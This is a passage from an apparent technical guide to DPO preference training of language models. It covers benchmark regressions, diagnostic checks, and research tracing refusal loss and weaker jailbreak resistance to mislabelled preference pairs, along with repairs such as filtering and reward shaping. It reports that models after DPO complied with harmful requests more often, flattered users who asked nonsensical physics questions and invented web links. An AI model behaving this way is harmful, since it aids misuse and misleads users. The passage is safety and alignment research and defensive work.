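| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| BigBenchHard | Varied reasoning puzzles | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
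| HumanEval | Python problems | 86.2 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, corrected for length | 12.2 | 36.1 | 32.8 |
| Average of 11 tests | | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

Tülu 3's own pairs used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of labelling by GPT-4o, but did no better overall than the weak pairs. More than a third of the gain in the average comes from the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, but the weak pairs still raised the other ten scores by more than 4 points on average. Only the HumanEval score fell, by the equivalent of about three problems.

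A smaller experiment shows how DPO can overshoot. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81, and the model made nearly every word a heading. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed. The pairs specified a direction of change but no stopping point, so DPO can turn a small, consistent difference in length or formatting into a very large change in behaviour.

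Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for a much simpler kind of model, which sorts points into two classes. Each model is a vector $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the correct vector $\theta^*$. If training favours the labels of a teacher $\theta_c$ over those of a less accurate teacher $\theta_r$, the student moves on average in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

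The part of $v$ that points along $\theta^*$ is the cosine of the first teacher's angle to $\theta^*$ minus the cosine of the second's. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate, however poor both are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. These do the most harm when they line up with the student's own errors, which rarely happens when there are many dimensions. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training for too long still does harm, because the student eventually picks up the teachers' errors.

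Geng and colleagues built 21 preference datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Benchmark gains from DPO grew with the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets left the model worse than the SFT checkpoint. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this was harmful because even the rejected answers were much better than the model's own, so DPO made good behaviour less likely.

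The run with the best capability scores also had a safety regression. Its average on three tests of refusing unsafe requests hardly changed (96.2 before, 96.3 after), but its average on three tests of resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on Tülu 3's own pairs also lowered the jailbreak average, to 79.1, so the shared prompts may be part of the cause. Qwen 2.5 3B is also easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so its answers to such prompts were probably the less safe ones.

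### Olmo 3: different losses in different models

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built pairs in the same way, with Qwen3 32B generating the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. They used only these pairs for the Think models, which reason at length before answering. For the Instruct models, which answer directly, they added pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 and some longer conversations. The table gives the change in points from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO model.

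| Test | Think 7B | Think 32B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | −2.0 | +0.3 | +14.5 | +12.2 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | +5.1 | +4.5 | +13.2 | +15.1 |
| BigBenchHard | −0.4 | +0.3 | +18.3 | +13.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | +7.3 | +6.1 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| IFEval | −2.0 | −3.3 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| MMLU | −0.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +6.7 | +9.5 | +21.5 | +27.5 |

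The Instruct models gained more in mathematics and reasoning, partly because they started much lower. Supervised fine-tuning had stopped helping the Think models. On a development version of the 7B model, more of it on the chosen answers lowered the average score across ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9.

Repeated evaluations of the same model varied with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on IFEval and 0.25 on MATH. The 7B scores are averages of three evaluations, so this variation is unlikely to explain either of Think 7B's two-point losses. But Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) retested the same two checkpoints in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* and found a gain of 0.8 points on MATH and a loss of 4.6 on IFEval. The mathematics loss therefore depends on the test setup, while the instruction-following loss appears in both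 sets of results. The size of the instruction-following loss at 32B is less certain, since another table in the Olmo 3 report implies a fall of 1.4 points instead of 3.3. Reinforcement learning then raised Think 7B's IFEval score to 88.2, above the SFT checkpoint's 77.9, so the loss did not persist in the finished model.

The source of the pairs also affected IFEval. On a development version of Instruct 7B, pairs from the two Qwen3 models alone lowered the score from 83.2 to 78.6. Adding the pairs ranked by GPT-4.1 brought it back to 83.0 and raised the average of nine tests from 57.6 to 60.4. About two-thirds of that rise came from a 17-point jump on BigBenchHard. When one score changes so much more than the rest, a developer should check whether the new pairs changed how the model states its answers.

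The team's first updated set of pairs, ranked by a stronger judge, did no better than the older Olmo 2 data, probably because nearly all the models writing the answers were good. The team then included answers from weak models for every prompt and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, which raised the average from 55.4 to 57.4.

More data did not always help either. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until training had used about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell, while the AIME 2024 score was still rising at that point. No single amount of data was best for every task, so the team trained on several amounts and chose among the resulting checkpoints. Adding more code prompts lowered the code scores.

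### Length control in Olmo 3

Larger models tend to write longer answers, so always choosing the larger model's answer also favours length. In a fifth of the unfiltered Olmo 3 pairs, the chosen answer was more than about 540 tokens longer. Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs for the Instruct models so that the two answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

The resulting model wrote much shorter answers and scored lower on AIME and MATH than a version trained with DPO but without the filter. The released Instruct 7B still gained 14.5 points on MATH over its SFT checkpoint. In informal tests, the team almost always preferred the shorter answers, and they accepted the lower scores.

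After reinforcement learning the order reversed, and the model that started from the shorter-answering checkpoint did better. The team attributes this to a limit of about 8,000 tokens on the 7B models' answers during reinforcement learning, within which a concise model could fit more useful reasoning. Training was also steadier from this checkpoint. A developer who plans to follow DPO with reinforcement learning should therefore be wary of rejecting a DPO checkpoint for a modest loss in mathematics if its answers have become much shorter.

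### Instella-MoE: a fault outside the DPO loss

Instella-MoE is an open mixture-of-experts model from the chipmaker AMD. In 26 of its 27 layers, a router sends each token to 6 of 64 small networks, known as experts. Only 2.8 billion of the model's 16 billion parameters are active for any one token. Training uses two load-balancing mechanisms to spread the work across experts. The first adds a bias to each expert's routing score and adjusts it after every step, according to whether the expert is getting too many tokens or too few. The second is a small extra loss that penalises uneven use.

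Liu and colleagues trained the model on the preference data for Olmo 3 Think 7B. The DPO run converged, but the model scored below its SFT checkpoint on benchmarks. The same recipe did not cause this loss in a dense model, where every token uses all the parameters, so they suspected the load balancing, which they had set up for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages.

The DPO learning rate was $8\times10^{-8}$, which is 1,250 times lower than in supervised fine-tuning, but the routing biases still moved by 0.001 per step. Training covered three-quarters of a pass through 150,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 440 steps, so an expert's bias could drift by as much as 0.44 while DPO barely changed the model's other weights.

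Liu and colleagues found that the router's first choice of expert differed between the SFT checkpoint and the DPO model for 54% of tokens. When they switched off both load-balancing mechanisms, that figure fell to 5%. The overlap between the two models' sets of six experts, measured as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either, rose from 0.42 to 0.94, or from roughly 3.5 shared experts to 5.8. Because they switched off both mechanisms together, the comparison doesn't show which one caused the changes, though judging by the arithmetic, it was probably the bias.

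With the fix, DPO raised the average of 12 tests from 71.6 to 72.7. Without AlpacaEval 2, the gain is about 0.7 points. LiveCodeBench rose by 4.7 points, but IFEval fell from 81.5 to 77.1. Olmo 3 Think 7B, which has a different architecture and pretraining, had also scored lower on IFEval after training on this dataset, so the preference pairs are the most likely cause of the drop.

### The limits of using two models

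In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (October 2026) give one reason why such pairs might do harm. They took a dataset in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from just two models, always treating the larger model's answer as chosen. They did this with five pairs of models.

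Training the SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B on the original data raised its average score on four tests by 4.8 points. Training it on the two-model datasets lowered that score by 0.1 on average, with results ranging from −0.9 to +0.7. GSM8K rose by 6.3 points with the original data and by an average of 0.5 with the two-model data. IFEval rose by 7.8 points with the original data and fell by 0.3 with the two-model data. The other six models that Curci and colleagues trained were released chat models, so they are a less direct test of what DPO does to an SFT checkpoint. Most of them also did better with the original data.

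The proposed cause is that each model has habits of style that give it away. Suppose that the larger model uses some feature, such as bold text, in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller model uses it in a share $p_r$. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected answers use bold text, a classifier can pick the chosen answer with 75% accuracy from bold text alone. Collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. With many models, the one that uses more bold text writes the chosen answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so bold text becomes less informative.

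The data fits this account. Qwen3 4B's answer was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in 55% of the original pairs. On GSM8K, a simple classifier using only formatting features separated chosen from rejected answers perfectly for one pair of models and fairly well for another. During training, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly was about 27 percentage points higher with two-model data than with the original data, but its benchmark scores were lower.

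This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of style, because the original data also had a judge. To test the effect of the number of models separately, Curci and colleagues used nine models and ranked them by benchmark scores instead of using a judge. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.8 points with two models to 2.0 with nine, compared with 3.8 for the original data. All of the four models except Mistral 7B improved in this way. Using more models therefore seems to recover only part of the difference.

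The successful Tülu run shows that two-model data can work. It may have helped that the chosen answers were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so the data did not simply favour longer answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the OLMo 2 models in the later study also wrote answers of similar length, and their pairs still gave poor results. The starting points differed too. Tülu started from an SFT checkpoint with 8 billion parameters, while the only SFT checkpoint in the later study had 1 billion, and the larger models there were finished chat models. Until someone varies these factors separately, a developer should treat two-model data as a cheap first attempt and check instruction following with particular care.

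### Finding the cause of a lower score

The same drop in a benchmark score can have different causes, and the fix may be new data, a different scorer or a change to the training code. These checks help to tell the main causes apart.

| Cause | Typical sign | Check that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Wrong answers however one asks the question | Ask in multiple-choice form and also sample many free answers; the loss appears in both |
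| Changed format | Correct content that the scorer rejects or can't read | Mark the saved outputs again with a second extraction rule; the loss shrinks |
| Changed length | Much shorter reasoning, or answers cut off at the token limit | Raise the limit or ask for full working; the score recovers |
| Noisy pairs | The model ranks training pairs better, but benchmarks don't improve | Relabel a sample blind, and try to predict the labels from style alone |
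| Architectural fault | Losses across unrelated tasks that a dense model doesn't show | Compare the router's choices before and after DPO on the same text |

The format and length checks should come first because they need no new training. In Yuan's study, correcting the extraction rule removed an apparent collapse on one task but left a real one on another. Sorting IFEval failures by type of instruction also helps. If most of them involve word limits or banned formatting, the model may have learnt a longer or more heavily formatted style without losing its general ability to follow instructions.

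A lower score after DPO should be attributed to lost knowledge only after changes in format and length have been ruled out. Lost knowledge was rare in these runs. In the main results for Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE, MMLU never fell by more than 0.1 points from SFT to DPO. Sampling many answers shows whether a model can still reach the right one. On AIME, Ettinger and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers per problem and found that DPO had also raised the share of problems solved at least once. If that share holds steady while average accuracy falls, the model can still solve the problems but does so less reliably.

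A control run with the labels reversed gives stronger evidence of noisy pairs than style alone, because good answers may really be longer or better organised. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to a weaker model's, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and with the labels reversed it fell to 63.2. If both versions of a dataset move the scores in the same direction by similar amounts, the labels have little effect.

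A developer who suspects an architectural fault can run the DPO code for a few hundred steps with the learning rate set to zero. This should leave the model unchanged. If its routing or scores move by more than the usual evaluation noise, something in the training code is altering the model independently of the DPO loss. In a model like Instella-MoE, this test would detect drifting routing biases but not the effect of the extra load-balancing loss, which acts through the learning rate. Testing for that effect requires a separate run with the load-balancing term switched off.

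## Finding and repairing preference pairs that reward harmful compliance

DPO can weaken a model's refusals through faulty labels as well as through likelihood displacement. A general preference dataset, collected to make a model more helpful, can include pairs in which the chosen answer helps with a harmful request and the rejected answer refuses. Training on these pairs teaches the model to comply with such requests.

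### How compliance becomes the chosen answer

Preference pairs can reward harmful compliance without anyone intending it. The preference data for Olmo 2 came from a pool of 20 models. According to Goodfire, which builds tools for studying the inside of AI models, several of the 20 answered each prompt and GPT-4o graded their answers against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the chosen answer, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected answer. If a prompt asks for something harmful in a set tone and length, and one model complies while another refuses, a judge that gives credit for following instructions will probably grade the refusal lower.

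Some Olmo 3 preference pairs were built from the responses of two Qwen3 models, without a judge. Such a pair rewards harmful compliance whenever the larger model complies with a harmful request and the smaller one refuses.

Preference pairs that reward harmful compliance often use fictional framing. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a training prompt that sets a request for illegal goods in an invented world without ethics. The chosen answer goes along with the story, and the rejected answer is a refusal.

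A pair that prefers help to refusal is not always a mistake, because its effect depends on the request.

| Request | Chosen answer helps, rejected answer refuses | Chosen answer refuses, rejected answer helps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Teaches harmful compliance | Teaches refusal |
| Harmless | Reduces over-refusal | Teaches over-refusal |

Deleting every pair in the first column would remove the pairs that reward harmful compliance, but also those that stop a model from refusing harmless requests. The CHES filter would not find the harmful pairs, because it selects pairs whose two answers are too similar, and the answers in the harmful pairs differ sharply.

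### Tracing Olmo 2's regression to particular pairs

In a Goodfire study of Olmo 2 7B, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found that when a harmful request included a formatting instruction, the DPO model complied much more often than the SFT checkpoint. They saw a similar jump on a second set of more naturally worded prompts, and a larger one in the 32B model. They then tried to find which of the 378,000 preference pairs were responsible, a task known as data attribution.

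Their method compares changes in the model's hidden states. They first had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, and added one to three formatting instructions to each. They sampled 100 answers per request from both checkpoints, with and without the instructions. For 150 requests, only the DPO model gave harmful answers, and only when the instructions were present.

For each of these 150 requests, Xiao and Aranguri passed the SFT checkpoint's refusal and the DPO model's harmful answer through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the hidden states over each answer. Subtracting the first average from the second gives a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They averaged the 150 directions into one, $v$, which they call a probe. They did the same subtraction for the chosen and rejected answers in every training pair $i$ and scored the pair by how well the two directions line up:

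$$d_i=\bar h(y_{w,i})-\bar h(y_{l,i}),\qquad \text{score}_i=\frac{v\cdot d_i}{\|v\|\,\|d_i\|}.$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state over an answer. The score is 1 if the pair pushes exactly in the direction of the unwanted behaviour, −1 if it pushes in the opposite direction, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

To check the probe, they added $v$ to the SFT checkpoint's hidden states during generation. The model then complied with many more of the harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but its answers to the same requests without one hardly changed. The probe had therefore captured this regression rather than harmful compliance in general.

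The highest-scoring pairs (up to 0.59) were mostly requests for crude, sexual or mocking writing, with detailed instructions on tone and content. In each, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs (down to −0.63), the chosen answer refused and the rejected one complied. Some of these pairs would teach a model to over-refuse. In one, the chosen answer declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The score therefore seems to separate compliance from refusal better than it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

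### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping models

A high score shows only a resemblance, so Xiao and Aranguri changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They tested each new model on 120 real user prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful compliance | Effect on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | No noticeable change |
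| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Small fall |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% | No significant change |

These are relative reductions. If the model trained on the original data complied 30% of the time, filtering would lower the rate to about 11%, swapping would lower it to 7%, and dropping the four models would lower it to 5%.

Filtering did not noticeably affect IFEval scores. The main text of the article also reports no decline on XSTest, but according to its appendix, both filtering and swapping slightly increased over-refusal. One would expect this from a score that does not clearly separate harmful from harmless requests.

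Swapping the answers in a pair can do more than filtering the pair out. Suppose that 600 pairs reward harmful compliance, 400 reward refusal, and all have the same influence. Removing 150 of the 600 still leaves a majority for compliance, 450 to 400, but swapping them creates a majority for refusal, 550 to 450. However, the 30,000 pairs make up 8% of the dataset, and many of them probably have nothing to do with safety. Swapping those unrelated pairs trains the model to prefer the answer with the lower grade, which may explain the small loss in mathematics. Even for a harmful request, swapping makes sense only if the rejected answer is a refusal worth imitating.

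To find the four models, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's chosen answers fell among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. They then removed every pair in which any of the four had written either answer. If all 20 models had written equally many answers, this would have removed about 37% of the dataset, far more than the 30,000 pairs removed in the other two experiments. They tried this with four ways of ranking the pairs, and each gave a different set of four models. The result is good evidence that the choice of source models matters, but it does not identify the four worst.

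They also compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. One used GPT-5-mini to score the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and put the pairs with the largest difference first. The other, a gradient method, estimated how each pair would change the model's weights and compared that with the change that would make harmful answers more likely. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two did better when they removed the smallest number tested.

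Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100, or $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 requests, which, going by the article's description, meant sampling and scoring about 3.2 million answers. The judge scored about 756,000 answers for $500, so at the same price per answer, scoring the 3.2 million would have cost around $2,100. The gradient method used the same 150 requests, but the judge needed neither the requests nor a finished DPO model. The judge may therefore be the cheapest of the three for a single audit. The probe becomes cheap when a developer reuses it, for example on several versions of a dataset.

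### Predicting regressions before training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, another Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find such problems before DPO, using only the SFT checkpoint and the preference data. They examined Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3's Instruct models. For the prediction experiments, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, not an Olmo model, on Dolci's supervised data and then on its preference pairs.

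They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's hidden states into thousands of features. Only a few features are active on any token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as apologising or writing a table. The prediction has four steps:

1. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 feature groups.
2. Group preference pairs by the concepts in their two answers, ignoring which answer each concept appears in. This gave 512 groups of pairs, with a median size of about 400.
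3. For each combination of the two, measure whether the features appear more often in chosen or in rejected answers, and compare this with the rest of the dataset.
4. Keep only differences that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

For pair $i$ and feature group $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be the share of the group's features active in the chosen answer minus the share active in the rejected one, after ignoring features that hardly appear. The measure for a group of pairs $B_k$ is

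$$\Delta_{k,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{i\in B_k}(u_{i,m})-\operatorname{mean}_{i\notin B_k}(u_{i,m}).$$

Suppose the average $u$ for refusal features is −0.20 among pairs about illegal activity and −0.02 elsewhere. The difference of −0.18 predicts that DPO will make refusals less common on that topic. Subtracting the average for the rest of the dataset matters because chosen answers may be longer, and longer answers activate more features of every kind.

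To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues generated answers from the models before and after DPO and measured how much each feature group changed. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second method, which starts from groups of similar prompts and predicts how answers to them will change, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of these groups cover only about 0.1% of the data, so they have little influence on training.

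These figures are impressive but easy to overinterpret, because the test prompts came from Dolci itself and the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements. An $R^2$ of 0.9 across feature groups is also weak evidence that the method predicts any one rare behaviour well, and many of the large changes may be harmless changes in style. The method is more useful for suggesting what to test than as a replacement for testing.

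It found behaviours that few people would think to test for. After DPO, the Llama model praised users who asked nonsensical physics questions, and it gave many more web links in answers on sensitive subjects, nearly all of them invented. It also predicted that the model would refuse less often, which the safety tests confirmed.

### Safety scores before and after DPO

Bhalla and colleagues compared four models before and after DPO. The Llama model and two Olmo models trained on Dolci's pairs, and Tülu 3 70B trained on its own set of 337,000 pairs. Each model's average score on several safety tests, where 1 is best, fell after DPO: Llama from 0.849 to 0.758, Olmo 3 7B from 0.874 to 0.830, Olmo 3.1 32B from 0.904 to 0.815 and Tülu 3 70B from 0.911 to 0.775. The DPO models were Goodfire's reproductions, not the official releases.

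The table shows three measures: harmful compliance; the share of harmless requests in the WildJailbreak test that the models answered; and average accuracy on 17 tests, mostly of reasoning and mathematics. The last two columns show DPO with the repairs that worked best.

| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | DPO without 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful compliance | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
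| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| | Accuracy | 40.4% | 43.4% | 42.9% | 42.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful compliance | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| | Accuracy | 54.1% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful compliance | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
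| | Accuracy | 58.8% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 68.9% |
| Tülu 3 70B | Harmful compliance | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| | Accuracy | 50.7% | 62.3% | 62.2% | 63.1% |

DPO made all four models more accurate and more willing to answer harmless requests, as well as more willing to answer harmful ones.

For the 5% filter, Bhalla and colleagues ran harmful and harmless prompts through the SFT checkpoint and took the difference between the average hidden states for the two sets as a refusal direction. They scored every answer by how strongly it pointed in that direction, then removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored most like a refusal relative to the chosen one, which is about 13,000 pairs on Dolci.

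Filtering brought harmful compliance below the SFT level in three models and back to that level in Llama, and accuracy fell by at most one point. All four filtered models still answered more harmless requests than their SFT checkpoints, but fewer than the unfiltered DPO models. Some drop is likely, because the filter applies regardless of whether the request is harmful, so it also removes pairs in which the rejected answer wrongly refused a harmless request.

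For the two smaller models, the table shows the best of several settings, so the results may be slightly too favourable. For the two larger models, Bhalla and colleagues tried only one setting of each of these two repairs, which makes the filtering result for Olmo 3.1 32B among the most convincing in the study.

### Reward shaping and two less reliable repairs

Reward shaping keeps all the pairs but changes how much the model learns from each. It adds a term to the margin $m$ in the DPO loss:

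$$-\log\sigma\big(m+\lambda\,(s_w-s_l)\big).$$

Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the standardised refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and $\lambda$ is a negative number. For example, if the chosen answer complies, the rejected one refuses and $s_w-s_l=-2$, then with $\lambda=-2$ the added term is +4. This has the same effect on the loss as if the model already ranked the pair correctly, so the pair's weight on the first training step falls from 0.5 to 0.018. If the two answers are swapped, the added term is −4 and the weight rises to 0.982.

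This explains why reward shaping can push harmful compliance so far below the SFT level. Besides muting the pairs that reward compliance, it nearly doubles the initial weight of those that reward refusal. But it does so for harmless requests too. Three of the four reward-shaped models answered fewer harmless requests than their SFT checkpoints, and Olmo 3 7B refused almost one in five. Part of the safety gain therefore came from the models refusing more often in general.

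Activation steering worked less well. It adds the refusal direction, or its opposite, to the model's hidden states during training. When Bhalla and colleagues steered the chosen answers, Tülu 3 70B's harmful compliance fell only from 19.7% to 17.9%. The direction also lost some of its power to control refusals, which suggests that the model had learned to bypass it. Steering the rejected answers towards refusal instead reduced harmful compliance to 8.8%. The steering already accounts for the refusal in those answers, so training does less to teach the model to avoid refusing.

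In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, hoping the model will link the behaviour to the instruction and won't show it once the instruction is gone. Bhalla and colleagues found that this didn't consistently improve safety and left it out of their safety results, although it had worked in an earlier experiment on traits they had planted in the data, such as constant references to goblins.

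### Olmo 3's values during training

Sun, Conmy and Engels found the same pattern using a different method in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. They tracked the values that Olmo 3 7B Instruct expressed at each stage of post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO.

They also predicted these changes from the preference data without training a model. They represented each value as a direction in the hidden states and measured how far the differences between chosen and rejected answers pointed along it. The predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of 0.741.

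However, most of the change during DPO came from a lower tendency to refuse, and Sun and colleagues think their method was probably detecting just that. A model that refuses less will seem to give less weight to many safety-related values at once. The finding therefore adds to the evidence that DPO made the model refuse less, but doesn't show that it changed dozens of separate values.

### Why the opposing pairs lost

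Data attribution ranks training pairs by how closely they resemble a behaviour, but some pairs will rank highest whether or not they caused it. Olmo 2's data also contained pairs that rewarded refusal, and the ranking does not explain why they failed to prevent the regression. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped test prompts and training pairs by similarity, they found two groups of harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused and the DPO model answered. The training pairs most similar to the first group rewarded compliance, but those most similar to the second rewarded refusal, and the model had still learned to comply.

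Pairs that reward compliance may outnumber those that reward refusal, or they may contrast the two behaviours more clearly. Or the model may have learned to favour help over refusal from harmless requests, where helping is usually right, and applied this to harmful ones. The model also answered more harmless requests, which fits this last explanation, but none of these experiments separates the three. A developer could test the last one by removing only the pairs that favour help over refusal on harmless requests and checking whether harmful compliance falls. If it does, deleting the obviously bad pairs will not remove the whole regression.

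The retraining results are therefore much stronger evidence than the rankings. They show that the selected pairs contributed to the regression, even if they were not its only cause. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Olmo and Dolci, similarly says that Goodfire traced part of Olmo's regression to such pairs.

### Behaviours that filtering does not remove

Refusal may be unusually easy to repair. The study *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested probes, judge models and gradient methods on supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, looking at natural behaviours such as bold formatting and presenting both sides of an argument. For most of these behaviours, removing the examples that a method picked out worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusal was the main exception. Removing 10% of the documents did not stop the model from telling users that their feelings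 were valid, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling". The same methods worked when the experimenters had deliberately mixed bad data with good.

Bhalla and colleagues also struggled to reverse narrow behaviours that DPO had amplified. On 100 prompts about sensitive subjects, the number of invented links rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after it. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer reduced the number only to 354. The share of benchmarks that the model could name from a description rose from 8% to 25%, and was 28% when they removed the relevant group of pairs. DPO also increased praise for nonsensical physics questions, and reward shaping reversed less than half of that increase.

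One likely reason is that the model had learned these behaviours earlier. For one unwanted type of fan fiction, the supervised data contained many more examples than the preference data. DPO may strengthen the behaviour through any pair that rewards something related to it, so removing the most obvious pairs leaves much of the effect.

Goodfire also has a commercial interest in these results, since it is building the techniques into a product called Silico. Other researchers have provided evidence of the regression. Sun and colleagues found it in Olmo 3, and Geng and colleagues had found weaker resistance to jailbreaks after training on Tülu 3's pairs. The evidence for the repairs comes mostly from Goodfire's own experiments, though the company acknowledges that its fixes for invented links and physics flattery were only partial.

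### Auditing a preference dataset

A developer can start without interpretability tools by having a judge model label each request as harmful or harmless and each answer as help or refusal. These labels sort the pairs into the four types in the first table, and only pairs that reward harmful compliance or over-refusal need attention. People should read a sample of each, especially requests with a fictional frame, where legitimate fiction and real help are hard to tell apart.

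For very large datasets, a probe can narrow the search first. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple probes filtered real post-training data for safety almost as well as a more elaborate attribution method, and ran about 20 times faster. The judge can then check the requests the probe picked out, which lets the developer keep pairs that correct needless refusals.

Removing a bad pair is the safer default. Swapping its labels has a stronger effect, but it trains the model to prefer the previously rejected answer, so someone should check that this answer is a good refusal. The developer should then repeat DPO twice from the same SFT checkpoint, once on the repaired data and once on the original data with the same number of pairs removed at random. If harmful compliance falls by similar amounts in both runs, the selected pairs were not the cause.

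## Mixing safety pairs with general preference pairs

Removing pairs that reward harmful compliance may not be enough to teach a model to refuse well, so many developers also add safety pairs. In these, the prompt is a harmful request and the chosen answer is a refusal or another safe reply. Developers have to decide how many safety pairs to add, where the answers should come from, which harmless requests to include, and whether to train on all the pairs at once.

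### How many safety pairs to add

The best-known ratio of safety to general data comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions, then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on each mixture. Each safety example paired a request written to provoke a harmful answer with GPT-3.5's response, usually a refusal. Without safety examples, 44 of LLaMA 7B's first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Mixtures with about 3% safety examples made the models much safer and hardly changed their scores on three standard tests. With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the mixture, LLaMA 7B refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest.

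A developer can't simply carry the 3% over to DPO. Pairs lose weight in the DPO loss once the model ranks them correctly, and safety pairs are often easy to rank, because a refusal looks so different from an answer that complies. If safety pairs make up a share $s$ of the data and have an average weight $w_s$, and the other pairs have an average weight $w_g$, the safety pairs' share of the total weight is

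$$\frac{s\,w_s}{s\,w_s+(1-s)\,w_g}.$$

Suppose that safety pairs are 10% of the data and have reached a margin of 4, while the general pairs are still at 0.5. Each safety pair then has a weight, $\sigma(-m)$, of 0.018 and each general pair has a weight of 0.378, so the safety pairs contribute about 0.5% of the total weight. This ignores differences in the gradients that these weights multiply, but it shows how far the influence of safety pairs can fall below their share of the data.

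Another difference is that Bianchi and colleagues started with models with no safety training, whereas DPO usually starts with an SFT checkpoint that already refuses many harmful requests. The general pairs may also push the model towards compliance, as they did in Dolci, and the safety pairs then have to offset this.

The number of pairs is also a poor guide to their effect. The third DPO attempt in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* used more than 28,000 ready-made pairs and did not make the model safer. Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates with roughly 18 well-chosen pairs, though their models already refused most harmful requests. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), which applied DPO to Qwen2.5 1.5B, an attack that suppresses refusals succeeded 24% of the time after training on 1,000 high-quality safety pairs, about the same as the 25% with 5,000 unfiltered pairs. These were single runs,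 so the small difference means little, but using five times as many pairs did not help.

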